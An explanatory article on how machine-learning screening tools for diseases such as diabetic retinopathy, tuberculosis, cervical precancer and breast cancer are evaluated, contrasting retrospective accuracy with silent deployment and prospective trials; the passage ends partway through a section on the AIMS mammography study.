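# Prospective evaluation of machine learning for public-health screening, and what field trials show that retrospective accuracy does not

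## What screening programmes count, and where machine learning enters

Public-health screening offers a test to people who have no symptoms of a disease and have not sought care for it. The aim is to find the few who have the disease, or are likely to have it, early enough for treatment to help. Well-known programmes look for breast cancer with mammograms, bowel cancer with stool tests, and diabetic eye disease with photographs of the retina. Some programmes now use machine learning, in which a computer derives a predictive model from past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The model helps either to choose whom to test or to read the test.

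Developers usually judge a screening model first by its accuracy on stored data. A health service needs to know whether using the model leads it to find more disease than the existing rule does. The existing rule is the criterion a programme already uses to decide whom to test or refer, such as an age band, a symptom list or the judgement of two human readers. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because the model acts at one step of a longer process and people drop out at the others.

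### The screening chain

*Screening programmes* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) guide for policy-makers in Europe, compares screening to a sieve. The test separates people who probably have a condition from people who probably do not, and a more exact test then shows which of the first group have it. The screening test is one step in a sequence: invite, test, confirm, refer, treat. The order varies a little; a woman with a suspicious mammogram, for instance, is referred to a clinic before she has the confirming tests. WHO also includes identifying who is eligible before the invitations and collecting outcomes at the end, to find out whom the programme missed. WHO warns that a programme works only if every part is in place.

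A model can enter this chain before the test, by choosing whom to invite. It scores each patient using data already in the health record, such as age, past diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. Hepatitis C, a viral liver infection that can go unnoticed for years, is a natural candidate. Martin, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Cost-Effectiveness of Machine Learning-Enabled Primary Care Identification of Hepatitis C Virus*, studied a model, built from American outpatient records, that identified infected patients an average of 6.5 months earlier than conventional testing did. That figure comes from the data used to train the model, on which a model tends to perform best. It is a reason to try the model in clinics, but a poor forecast of its performance there.

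Machine learning can also enter at the reading of the test. In the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two trained readers look at every mammogram, and an arbitration process settles disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* lists several possible jobs for software: replacing one of the two readers, supporting the readers' decisions, or sorting mammograms so that people spend less time on those that look safe. Part of the motive is a staff shortage. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and the same paper cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. A reading tool could therefore be worth using if it found the same number of cancers with less labour, whereas a tool that chooses whom to test has to find more cases, or as many cases with fewer tests.

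### An invented programme

Suppose a health service has 100,000 registered adults, and 500 of them have an undiagnosed infection. The prevalence, the share of the population with the infection, is 0.5%. A model scores every adult's record, and the service offers a blood test to everyone whose score is high enough. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the blood test is never wrong.

Two measures describe how well the model sorts people. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves alone. Let both be 90%. The model then flags 450 of the 500 infected people (true positives) and misses 50 (false negatives). Of the 99,500 uninfected people it correctly passes over 89,550 (true negatives) and wrongly flags 9,950 (false positives). A third measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), is the share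 of people flagged and checked who turn out to have the disease. If the service could check everyone it flagged, the three would be:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 450 ÷ 500 = 90%
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 89,550 ÷ 99,500 = 90%
- PPV = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 450 ÷ 10,400 = 4.3%

So about 22 healthy people get a worrying letter for every infected person who gets one, from a model that is right nine times out of ten. This happens because the infection is rare. Raising specificity by one percentage point would prevent 995 false alarms here, while raising sensitivity by one point would detect five more cases. If the prevalence were 5%, with everything else unchanged, the PPV would be 32%. WHO makes the same point about mammograms, which produce more false positives in countries where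 breast cancer is less common. This is one reason a PPV measured in one population may not hold in another. It is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tuned on and the data it meets in use.

A real service would also struggle to fill in the first formula. The 50 infected people the model missed never get a blood test, so nobody knows how many there are. Estimates that ignore this gap have verification bias, which arises when only some people, usually those who looked suspicious, get the definitive test.

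### Scores and thresholds

The model produces a score, and the result counts as positive if the score is above a set threshold. Sensitivity and specificity describe a model at one threshold. If the service lowers the threshold, it catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

When researchers want a single figure that covers all thresholds, they usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected person has a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected person. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

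The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would make even people at extreme risk appear safe but leave the AUROC unchanged. They regard the AUROC as a sound measure of how well a model separates the sick from the healthy, but they hold that no AUROC value makes a model useful. Usefulness depends on the decision threshold, which should reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever that chance is above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. A blood test is much less of a burden than surgery, so 22 false alarms per case might be tolerable in the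 invented programme.

### From people flagged to cases found

The service sends its 10,400 letters, and 40% of the people who receive one come in, a share called the uptake. The service does 4,160 blood tests and finds 180 infections if infected people attend as readily as everyone else. Suppose all 180 start treatment.

Of the 320 infected people still without a diagnosis, the model missed 50, and the other 270 were sent a letter but did not attend. At the same uptake, a model with 100% sensitivity would add only 20 cases. Raising uptake from 40% to 50% with the current model would add 45. Studies on stored data cannot show this because they do not test whether people respond to an invitation. Assuming 40% uptake across all groups also probably overestimates the number of cases the programme would find. WHO cites evidence that better-off people at low risk tend to take part in screening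 more than deprived people at higher risk.

Four further measures describe what the programme achieved. Yield is the number of cases found per 100 people tested, here 180 ÷ 4,160 × 100, or 4.3. The number needed to screen (NNS) is the number of people tested for each case found, here 4,160 ÷ 180, or 23. Coverage is the share of all undiagnosed cases in the population that the programme finds, here 180 ÷ 500, or 36%. Lift is the yield under the model divided by the yield under the existing rule.

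Lift is measured against another rule. Suppose the service's existing rule selects an age band of 35,000 people, including 350 of the 500 infected, and uptake is again 40%. Suppose the service also tries a higher threshold on the same model, which lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 98%.

| | Age band | Model, lower threshold | Model, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 35,000 | 10,400 | 2,290 |
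| Infected people among them | 350 | 450 | 300 |
| People tested (40% uptake) | 14,000 | 4,160 | 916 |
| Cases found | 140 | 180 | 120 |
| Yield per 100 tested | 1.0 | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| NNS | 100 | 23 | 7.6 |
| Lift over the age band | – | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| Coverage | 28% | 36% | 24% |

Raising the threshold triples the yield but misses 60 more cases. At the higher threshold, the model has a lift of 13 over the age band but finds 20 fewer infections. The AUROC is the same in both model columns because the model is the same. The higher threshold may still suit a clinic that can afford only 1,000 blood tests, which would find 120 cases with the model and about ten with the age band. But if a report gives the lift without the coverage, readers can't tell whether the programme finds more disease.

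The same trade-off appears in real programmes. *Research on large-scale tuberculosis screening in the elderly rural population* describes the screening of 72,716 people aged 65 and over in Jiangshan, China, with an overall NNS of 389. Among the 433 people who had had tuberculosis before, the NNS was 11. Dividing each group's size by its NNS gives about 187 cases in all and about 39 among people with a history of the disease, so screening only that group would have missed roughly four in five of the cases that the full programme found. Screening only men would have found about 139 of the 187 cases, at a much higher NNS of 249.

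*The effectiveness and efficiency of diabetes screening in Ontario, Canada* distinguishes efficiency, the number of people tested per new diagnosis, from population effectiveness, the number of cases that remain undiagnosed after five years. To estimate the undiagnosed cases, the researchers divided the number of untested people by the number tested per diagnosis, which assumes that diabetes is as common among untested people as among tested people. Doctors tend to test patients they are worried about, so the estimate may well be too high. Estimates of coverage nearly always rest on some assumption of this sort, which may be why studies report yield more readily.

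The vocabulary is not standard. *Yield, NNS and prevalence of screening for DM and hypertension* notes that some papers calculate yield as PPV, and it defines NNS as the number of people screened to prevent one death or other adverse event, which is far larger than the number tested per case found. WHO uses coverage for the share of eligible people who have been screened. In its example, a country that can invite people in only one small area has an uptake of 80% but a coverage of 15%. Yield and NNS also depend on where counting starts. If all 100,000 people had already had the scan that the invented model reads, the same 180 cases would mean a yield of 0.18 and an NNS of 556.

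### Why more disease found is not yet a benefit

Some of the 180 people may gain nothing from their diagnosis. Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease that would never have caused harm in the person's lifetime, because it would have stayed the same, gone away or grown so slowly that the person died of something else first. Unlike with a false positive, the disease is present. Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they offer treatment to everyone diagnosed. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) reproduces the estimate the English breast screening programme gives women: for every 200 women screened regularly between 50 and 70, screening saves about one life and finds about three cancers that would never have become life-threatening. Such estimates vary a good deal by method and country.

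For other people, the disease is dangerous but earlier diagnosis does not change when they die. Without screening, a man might notice symptoms at 67 and die at 70. If screening finds his disease at 64 but earlier treatment works no better, he still dies at 70, yet his survival after diagnosis doubles from three years to six. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias, and it makes survival after diagnosis a poor measure of a screening programme. Case counts can also mislead. WHO reports that more screening for thyroid cancer in Italy led to a large rise in diagnoses but no change in deaths, most likely because of overdiagnosis.

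The NHS-Galleri trial shows that a promising screening test may not have a proven benefit. Researchers took blood from about 142,000 people in England at enrolment and again 12 and 24 months later, and tested the samples from a randomly chosen half for many cancers at once. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, reports that yearly testing did not significantly reduce diagnoses of advanced cancer across the 12 types that the researchers had specified beforehand. Even a reduction would not have shown whether fewer people died. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises British governments on screening, asks for evidence that the test is accurate and that the whole pathway is deliverable and affordable, and for convincing evidence that early intervention improves outcomes (*What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend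 screening*, 2026).

### Which study can observe which link

In a retrospective study, researchers run a model on existing data with known outcomes. In a prospective study, they fix the model and the study plan first, then apply them to people as they arrive. Prospective studies differ greatly in how much of the screening process they cover. Where a randomised trial is feasible, the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria* treat it as the expected standard for a new programme.

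- Retrospective accuracy studies cover the flag alone: sensitivity, specificity and AUROC on people whose outcomes are on file.
- Silent deployment, in which a model runs on current patients while nobody acts on its output, covers the flag under present conditions, including how many people the model would send for testing.
- Outreach studies, in which staff contact the people a model has flagged, add invitation, uptake and test results, and so give a real yield. They give coverage only if somebody also looks for disease among the people not flagged.
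- Randomised trials of whom to test compare the cases found under a model with those found under the existing rule. Natural experiments do the same where a change of policy happens to create two comparable groups.
- Trials of AI reading cover the reading of the test, the decision to recall and the confirmed diagnosis. Those with long enough follow-up can also count interval cancers, the cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds that the earlier round did not detect.
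- Trials that follow people into care cover referral and treatment.
- Observation of working programmes can take in the whole chain at ordinary scale, usually without a randomised group for comparison.

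## Accuracy studies on stored data

A retrospective accuracy study is usually the first evidence that anyone has about a screening model.

### How researchers build one

Researchers first assemble the cases, which may be health records, retinal photographs or X-rays. They then choose a reference standard, the result treated as the truth for each case. The standard may be a biopsy, a laboratory culture or the agreed opinion of expert graders.

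Researchers who are also developing the model split the cases into three sets. They train the model on the training set. They compare versions and adjust settings on the validation set, so the finished model partly fits that set too. They hold back the test set until the model is final, then compare the model's output on those cases with the reference standard and report the AUROC, and sensitivity and specificity at a chosen threshold.

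Holding back a test set makes a real difference to the accuracy a study reports. *The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* (Desai, Befano and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that reads photographs of the cervix. Its AUROC was 0.94 on the validation set but 0.86 on held-back images from the same study. The lower figure still comes from internal validation, because the test images came from the same source as the training images, whereas external validation uses images from a different source.

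Because the data already exist, these studies can be very large. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* compares seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 American veterans. Stored data also allow a fair comparison of products, because every product can be run on the same images. If two clinics each use a different product, any difference in their results may come from differences between their patients.

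### Four eye-screening systems on the same photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screeners call it referable when it is serious enough for a specialist to see the patient. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a study, published in August 2026, that tested four commercial systems on 2,068 photographs from 689 people with diabetes in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. No developer had used the photographs to build its system. Trained graders from the English screening programme set the reference standard, and a senior grader settled their disagreements.

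Of the 689 people, 379 had referable disease. The table also gives the PPV calculated from each system's sensitivity and specificity, for this sample and for a population where 10% have referable disease.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in the sample (55% with disease) | PPV at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% | 79% | 26% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 81% | 27% |
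| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 83% | 30% |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 83% | 31% |

Medios, the most sensitive system, produced 355 true positives (93.7% of 379) and 92 false positives (29.7% of the 310 people without referable disease). Its PPV in this sample is therefore 79% (355 of 447). If it screened 1,000 people, 10% of whom had referable disease, it would produce 94 true positives and 267 false positives, so only about one referral in four would be correct. This assumes the same sensitivity and specificity, which may be optimistic if the second population has milder disease.

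Prevalence also changes which system looks best. In the sample, Medios finds 37 more people with referable disease than Ophtai does and raises 27 more false alarms, which is less than one extra false alarm per extra case. At 10% prevalence, the ratio is about eight to one. A programme with few eye specialists might accept the first ratio but not the second.

The study was too small to identify a best system, and that was not its aim. Some of the differences between systems may come from where each company set its referral threshold and not from how well the software ranks eyes. Three of the four systems flagged all 93 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and the fourth, SELENA+, missed one.

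When the researchers excluded images that human graders could not grade, sensitivity rose for every system, to between 91.2% and 96.6%. A company that reported results only for gradable images would therefore overstate how well its system would perform in a clinic. The researchers identified 26 systems, but only four met the study criteria, agreed to take part and allowed open publication. Several developers declined or did not reply. Companies that expect a poor result have more reason to refuse, so the four systems tested may be better than the market as a whole.

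Factors other than accuracy also affect the choice of product. The International Centre for Eye Health picked SELENA+ for a randomised trial in Tanzania before this comparison existed. Its *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* (2025) lists reasons including regulatory approval, published results from Zambia and the ability to work offline, since rural hospitals have limited internet access and Tanzanian law restricts sending patients' images abroad.

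### Seven chest X-ray algorithms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores medical images for signs of disease. Tuberculosis programmes use it on chest X-rays and send people with high scores for a laboratory test. In *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) ran seven CAD products on X-rays from 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. They set every product to 90% sensitivity and compared specificity, which avoids the problem of differing thresholds in the Tanzanian eye study.

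Specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Out of 1,000 people without tuberculosis, the best product would flag 265 for an unnecessary laboratory test and the worst 691. Three of the seven products, CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR, met the minimum target for a triage test of 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity.

Accuracy also varied by country and by type of patient. Setting a separate threshold for each population reduced this variation, except among people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people with a history of tuberculosis. A new threshold cannot help when the software is worse at telling sick from healthy, as may well be the case for lungs scarred by earlier tuberculosis. These exceptions matter because 21% of the people in the study had a history of tuberculosis and 13% had HIV.

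Everyone in the study had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. The results therefore apply to triage of people with symptoms, and much less to screening a village where most people feel well.

### Sources of error in stored data

Verification bias is the hardest problem in testing whether a model finds more disease than the existing rule. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 mammograms, 100 are from women with cancer. Radiologists recalled 80 of these women, and biopsies confirmed the disease, but the records list the other 20 as healthy. A model flags 72 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so its true sensitivity is 82%, compared with 80% for the radiologists. But the stored data give a sensitivity of 90% (72 of 80) for the model and 100% for the radiologists, because the only known cancers are the ones the radiologists found. The ten extra cancers the model found count as false alarms.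 Following the women for several years partly corrects this, because some of the missed cancers are later diagnosed.

Health records have a similar gap. Developers can be sure of a patient's hepatitis C status only if the patient was tested, and doctors mostly test people they suspect are infected. A model trained only on tested patients may partly learn whom doctors already suspect, but a screening programme needs it to find infected people doctors have missed. If the developers instead label everyone without a test as uninfected, some of those labels will be wrong.

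The mix of cases in a dataset can also make a model look more accurate than it would be in practice. Desai and colleagues found that their cervical model easily separated clear precancers from clearly normal images, but its scores overlapped much more once they added the equivocal images that clinicians see every day. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Cervical Cancer Screening on Images Taken during Visual Inspection*, a systematic review, concludes that most studies in this field used small sets of highly selected images that did not reflect how common the disease is among screened women.

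Researchers often discard poor images, partly because they have no reliable label for them. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Australian clinics, shows how much this can affect measured accuracy. The main analysis covered 203 people, and the software caught 31 of the 32 with referable disease, a sensitivity of 96.9%. The analysis excluded 33 people whose photographs human graders could not grade. The software gave a result for 29 of them anyway and flagged 22. Under the least favourable assumption about their eyes, sensitivity would have been 85.9%. A clinic can't exclude these people and has to photograph them again or refer them.

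A threshold chosen on the same data used to report accuracy may not perform as well on other data. In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) tested a CAD product on 1,890 stored X-rays and selected the threshold at which its sensitivity matched WHO's target for a screening tool. The product was therefore bound to reach the target on those X-rays. It is unclear whether it would do so elsewhere at the same threshold, especially because 91.5% of the people in the study had at least one symptom. People with TB but no symptoms probably have less visible disease and lower scores, so this threshold could miss more of them.

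Distribution shift also occurs when a product is used on a different mix of patients. Glance's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports a comparison of eight systems on images from a London eye-screening programme. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the false-positive rate ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%, and for a single product it could differ by as much as 44 percentage points between population groups. With differences that large, a product's average result in one city is a poor guide to its average in a town with different residents.

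### When the study has to guess what readers would do

The last problem arises when people and software share the work. Some products are meant to remove low-risk mammograms from the radiologist's queue. Researchers often simulate this by deleting the mammograms the software would have removed from an old set and keeping the radiologists' original decisions on the rest. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (by Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration) points out that this method assumes radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as they did before. A radiologist who knows that the easy cases have gone might become more suspicious of the others, or might trust the software and relax, and the old decisions can't show whether either would happen.

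Removing mammograms in the simulation can only take away recalls, so sensitivity must stay the same or fall, and specificity must stay the same or rise. A simulation of this kind therefore cannot show that the software helps radiologists find more cancer.

Fan and colleagues tried to determine whether higher specificity justifies lower sensitivity. They used a simulation by Yala and colleagues on 26,540 American mammograms, in which software removed 19.3% of the cases. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. They weighed the two changes using an earlier estimate, inferred from American radiologists' behavior, that catching a cancer is worth 162 times as much as sparing a healthy woman a recall.

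At the study's prevalence of 0.7%, 100,000 mammograms would include 700 with cancer. Screening with the software would detect 3.5 fewer of these cancers, a loss of 3.5 × 162 = 567 units. It would also spare about 695 healthy women a recall, a gain of 695 units. The net gain of 128 units is small compared with the uncertainty in every number used to calculate it, and Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement.

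They reached the same conclusion about a Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues. In the simulation, removing 70% of cases before any radiologist saw them cut recalls from 3.2% to 1.2% of women, but also cut cancers detected from 0.61% to 0.53%, or about 80 fewer cancers per 100,000 women. A health service short of radiologists might still want some version of this trade to save their time, but it would not detect more cancers.

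### Automated visual evaluation of the cervix

Several of these errors occurred in one project, automated visual evaluation (AVE), whose developers have been unusually open about them. Cervical cancer usually develops slowly from precancer, abnormal tissue that doctors can treat before it becomes dangerous. Where laboratories are scarce, health workers often look for precancer by applying dilute acetic acid, which turns suspicious tissue white, and inspecting the cervix by eye. This method is cheap but unreliable. AVE instead uses a model to assess a photograph of the cervix.

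*An Observational Study of Deep Learning and Automated Evaluation of Cervical Images* (2019) used archived photographs from 9,406 women in Guanacaste, Costa Rica. Researchers had followed the women for seven years in the 1990s and used a tumour registry to trace cancers for up to 18 years, so verification bias was a smaller problem than usual. Automated visual evaluation (AVE) had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for the original human reading of the photographs and 0.71 for cytology, the examination of cervical cells under a microscope. In the press release *AI approach outperformed human experts in identifying cervical precancer*, the US National Cancer Institute, whose scientists helped lead the work, said that AVE had "the potential to revolutionize cervical cancer screening".

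The developers found problems when they looked beyond that archive. The models gave an answer for any image, including blurred photographs and one that did not show a cervix, which a model called negative. Their answers could also change between photographs of the same woman. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022) shows two photographs of the same precancerous cervix, taken during one visit. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (precancer), a model scored one photograph 0.01 and the other 0.98. Across the cervical test set, the model's classification changed between photographs of the same woman 23% of the time, which a study with one photograph per woman could not have detected.

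Lemay and colleagues reduced the problem with Monte Carlo dropout, in which the software scores each photograph many times, randomly switching off parts of the model each time, and averages the scores. The disagreement rate fell to 13%, which is still high for a test that might decide whether a woman gets treatment. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 75%.

Ahmed, Befano and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening*, then redesigned AVE using 17,013 images from 9,462 women. They ranked candidate models on repeatability first and accuracy second, and added a third category, indeterminate, for images that experts find hard to classify. The chosen model classified one image as normal and the other as precancer in only 0.69% of image pairs. It had an AUROC of 0.89 when they combined it with the woman's type of human papillomavirus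 (HPV), the infection that causes nearly all cervical cancer. In the normal group, 85.7% of women had no biopsy result, but nearly all of these women had tested negative for HPV. A negative test makes precancer very unlikely, so it was a sensible substitute for a biopsy.

The new model was consistent, but its accuracy did not carry over to a new camera. *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* (Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,669 photographs that clinics in six countries had taken with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone. Its AUROC for precancer was 0.82 on images from the older cameras but 0.60 on the phone images, not far above chance. It classified none of the phone images as normal, although its results for repeated photographs of the same woman still agreed well.

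When the researchers retrained the model with phone images from five of the countries and tested it on the sixth, Bolivia, the AUROC for precancer recovered to 0.79. They concluded that changing the camera affects accuracy more than changing the country. That seems plausible, but the Bolivian test included only 15 women with precancer, and the AUROC for recognising normal images was just 0.70. Retraining does not always require many patients. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping*, a team adapted AVE to the same phone using images from 40 local women in each of the three categories.

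The developers also narrowed AVE's use to women who test positive for HPV. Desai and colleagues note that about 1% of women in the general population have precancer, compared with more than 5% of those with HPV. Restricting AVE to women with HPV therefore raises its PPV, and it spares most women the photograph. *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study* describes the resulting strategy. Women take their own vaginal samples for an HPV test, and those who test positive have their risk assessed from HPV type and the AVE result together. Treatment then goes to the women at highest risk.

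PAVE is a prospective study. *Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy combining human papillomavirus genotyping* (Befano and Kalpathy-Cramer, 2025) reports its first results, which covered 1,832 HPV-positive women in nine countries. *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (DeSanjosé, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the study had enrolled 50,450 women and had complete data for 7,535 who were HPV-positive. The protocol sent every HPV-positive woman for imaging and biopsy regardless of her AVE result, which guards against verification bias in this group. Severe precancer or cancer was present in 5.9% of the women without known HIV and 12.2% of those with HIV. The risk ranged from 1.8% in women with the least dangerous HPV types and a normal AVE result to 42.6% in women with HIV, the most dangerous HPV type and a severe AVE result.

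This is a much firmer basis for AVE than the 2019 study was, though the range of 1.8% to 42.6% reflects HPV type and HIV status as well as AVE. AVE predicted risk independently of HPV type, but the summary results do not show how much it contributed. The analysis may also cover little more than half of the women with HPV, since at least 27% of participants had it, which would be more than 13,600 women if nearly all of those enrolled had a valid test. The study does not compare the number of precancers found with AVE to the number health workers would have found by eye.

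Egemen and Schiffman, in *Artificial intelligence–based image analysis in clinical testing*, count their own early cervical work among the projects whose outstanding reported accuracy was followed by a "disappointing lack of confirmation". They advise developers to treat an algorithm like any other medical test by defining exactly what it is meant to detect, checking its repeatability on borderline cases, validating it on outside data and converting its output into a patient's absolute risk.

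### Why start with stored data at all

Retrospective studies can eliminate weak tools before anyone depends on them. Software that can't separate sick people from healthy ones on stored cases has little chance of doing so in a busy clinic. Worodria and colleagues showed that four of seven CAD products fell short of the triage target without putting any patients at risk. Stored images also revealed AVE's failure with a phone camera. If a programme had used that model on that phone, no one would have been reassured, and many healthy women might have had unnecessary treatment. This was a realistic worry because companies were already selling AVE-type products with little evidence that they worked, as Desai and colleagues noted in 2021.

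A good result on stored data is therefore a reason to go on to a prospective study, and a bad one is usually a reason to stop. But a poor score may reflect a problem with one combination of model and device rather than with the whole approach. AVE, for example, failed with one camera and recovered after retraining. Verification bias can also make a good tool score poorly. In the invented mammogram example, the model found more cancers than the radiologists did but scored worse, and nobody would discover the mistake without examining the women it had flagged.

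## Running the model on current patients without acting on its output

Stored mammograms and X-rays come from past patients and the machines used at the time. To learn how a model performs on today's patients, a clinic can use silent deployment, in which the model scores them but staff don't see the scores, so its mistakes harm nobody. A prospective accuracy study also uses new patients, but its researchers plan in advance to give them a definitive test, so that they can compare each score with the test result.

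### The steps of a silent deployment

1. Researchers freeze the model. They fix the software version, the starting threshold and the rules on who is eligible, and they write the analysis plan before the first patient arrives.
2. Engineers connect the software to live data. It has to detect each new case in the clinic's records system, fetch the right images and send back a result.
3. The system logs every score with its time and software version, and every case that the software rejected or failed to process. Researchers also record what staff decided without it.
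4. Researchers obtain the reference standard. They can wait for ordinary care to produce diagnoses, which is cheap but leaves verification bias, because a person flagged only by the software goes home untested. Or they can give everyone the definitive test.
5. They compare the share of people flagged with the share the clinic could handle, and move the threshold if necessary. Results from before and after the move need separate analysis.
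6. They decide whether to go on to a study in which staff see the output, to retrain the model, or to stop.

Stored datasets have usually been cleaned before a model runs on them, so a silent study often exposes mundane problems that researchers did not expect, such as missing images, odd file formats and ineligible patients. The model may also flag a very different share of people than the stored data suggested. But a silent study cannot show how staff would respond to the output or whether patients would come back for more tests, because neither group sees it.

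### AIMS on stored mammograms

The Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS) study tested Google's mammography system in a retrospective study, a silent deployment and a study with human readers. The system was intended to replace the second of the two readers in the NHS breast screening programme. ISRCTN, a British registry of clinical studies, lists AIMS as registered in advance.

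*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the retrospective and silent phases of a study by a team from Google, universities and NHS hospitals. For the retrospective phase, the team analysed mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. They counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months. That gave 2,001 cancers: 876 found by screening at the time, 336 interval cancers, and 789 found at the next screening round about three years later.

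By this standard the software's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the count included cancers that the programme had not found at the time. These made up more than half of the total, and some were probably not yet visible. Among the cancers found at the time, the software's sensitivity was 91.3%. The long follow-up also reduced verification bias.

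The software flagged 25.0% of the women who later had interval cancers. It marked the actual lesion in only 58.1% of those flagged cases, so it correctly located about 15% of interval cancers. In the other flagged cases, a radiologist who followed the software's mark would have looked in the wrong place.

Specificity was 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the first reader. The difference was well within the non-inferiority margin of five percentage points that the researchers had set in advance. But that margin was generous. The first reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of healthy women, so software that wrongly flagged twice as many could still have come close to passing.

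The researchers then used stored data to simulate the software as second reader. In the simulation, cancers detected before arbitration rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at services that arbitrate every recall, and total reading time across the services fell by 32%.

### AIMS on live mammograms

The silent phase ran between November 2023 and February 2024, for about two months at each of two London services with 12 screening sites in total. A relay computer checked the national screening software for new clinic lists, fetched the mammograms, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent the images to Google's system. The median time from screening to result was 17.7 minutes for Google's system and about two days for the first human reading.

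The researchers analysed 9,266 of 10,878 cases. Automatic checks excluded women with breast implants, women having special high-risk screening, and cases with technical faults or with more or fewer than the standard four images. In routine use, cases that the software can't process would still need two human readers, so a service could not drop all its second readers.

The first serious problem was the recall rate, the share of women a reader would call back for more tests. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues found that the software would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first reader, and they raised the threshold.

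| | First reader's recall rate | Software's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Service 1, raised threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 2, raised threshold | 4.7% | 10.0% |

At the initial threshold, the software would have recalled about 440 of 3,678 women, while the first readers recalled about 175. The researchers wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first readers' rate. After they changed the threshold, the software just met that target at Service 1 but was still more than five points above the first readers' rate at Service 2.

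The software ranked the new mammograms as well as the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both when calculated for each breast separately. The threshold was wrong because the researchers had set it using data from around 2016, and the scores had drifted upwards since then. One likely cause was newer X-ray equipment. In the stored data, the software had already recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine but 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model. Few of the stored images came from the newer machine, so the overall average hid the difference. The human readers were also recalling fewer healthy women than before, particularly at Service 2.

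A new threshold can correct a general rise in scores, but the researchers had to choose it without knowing which of the flagged women had cancer, so they used the recall rate instead. That is reasonable after two weeks, when few outcomes are known, but a high enough threshold will always produce an acceptable recall rate, even if it misses many cancers. The weekly figures also varied a lot, which makes real drift hard to distinguish from chance.

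The deployment also exposed practical obstacles. The national screening software could not receive the AI result automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not supply. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still used paper to pass cases from one reader to the next. National rules also required two human readers.

The silent phase included only 73 cancers, all found by the ordinary programme within three months. If the software flagged a woman and the human readers did not, she was not recalled, so nobody could tell whether recalling her would have led to a false alarm or an early diagnosis. The phase therefore could not confirm the extra detection that the retrospective results had suggested. It was also too small to check whether the software worked equally well for different groups of women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that this would take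 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

### What happened when readers could overrule the software

In arbitration, a panel of readers can reject a correct recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes how the AIMS researchers tested this with 22 readers and stored mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. The human arm used each woman's two original readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader with the software. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every recall.

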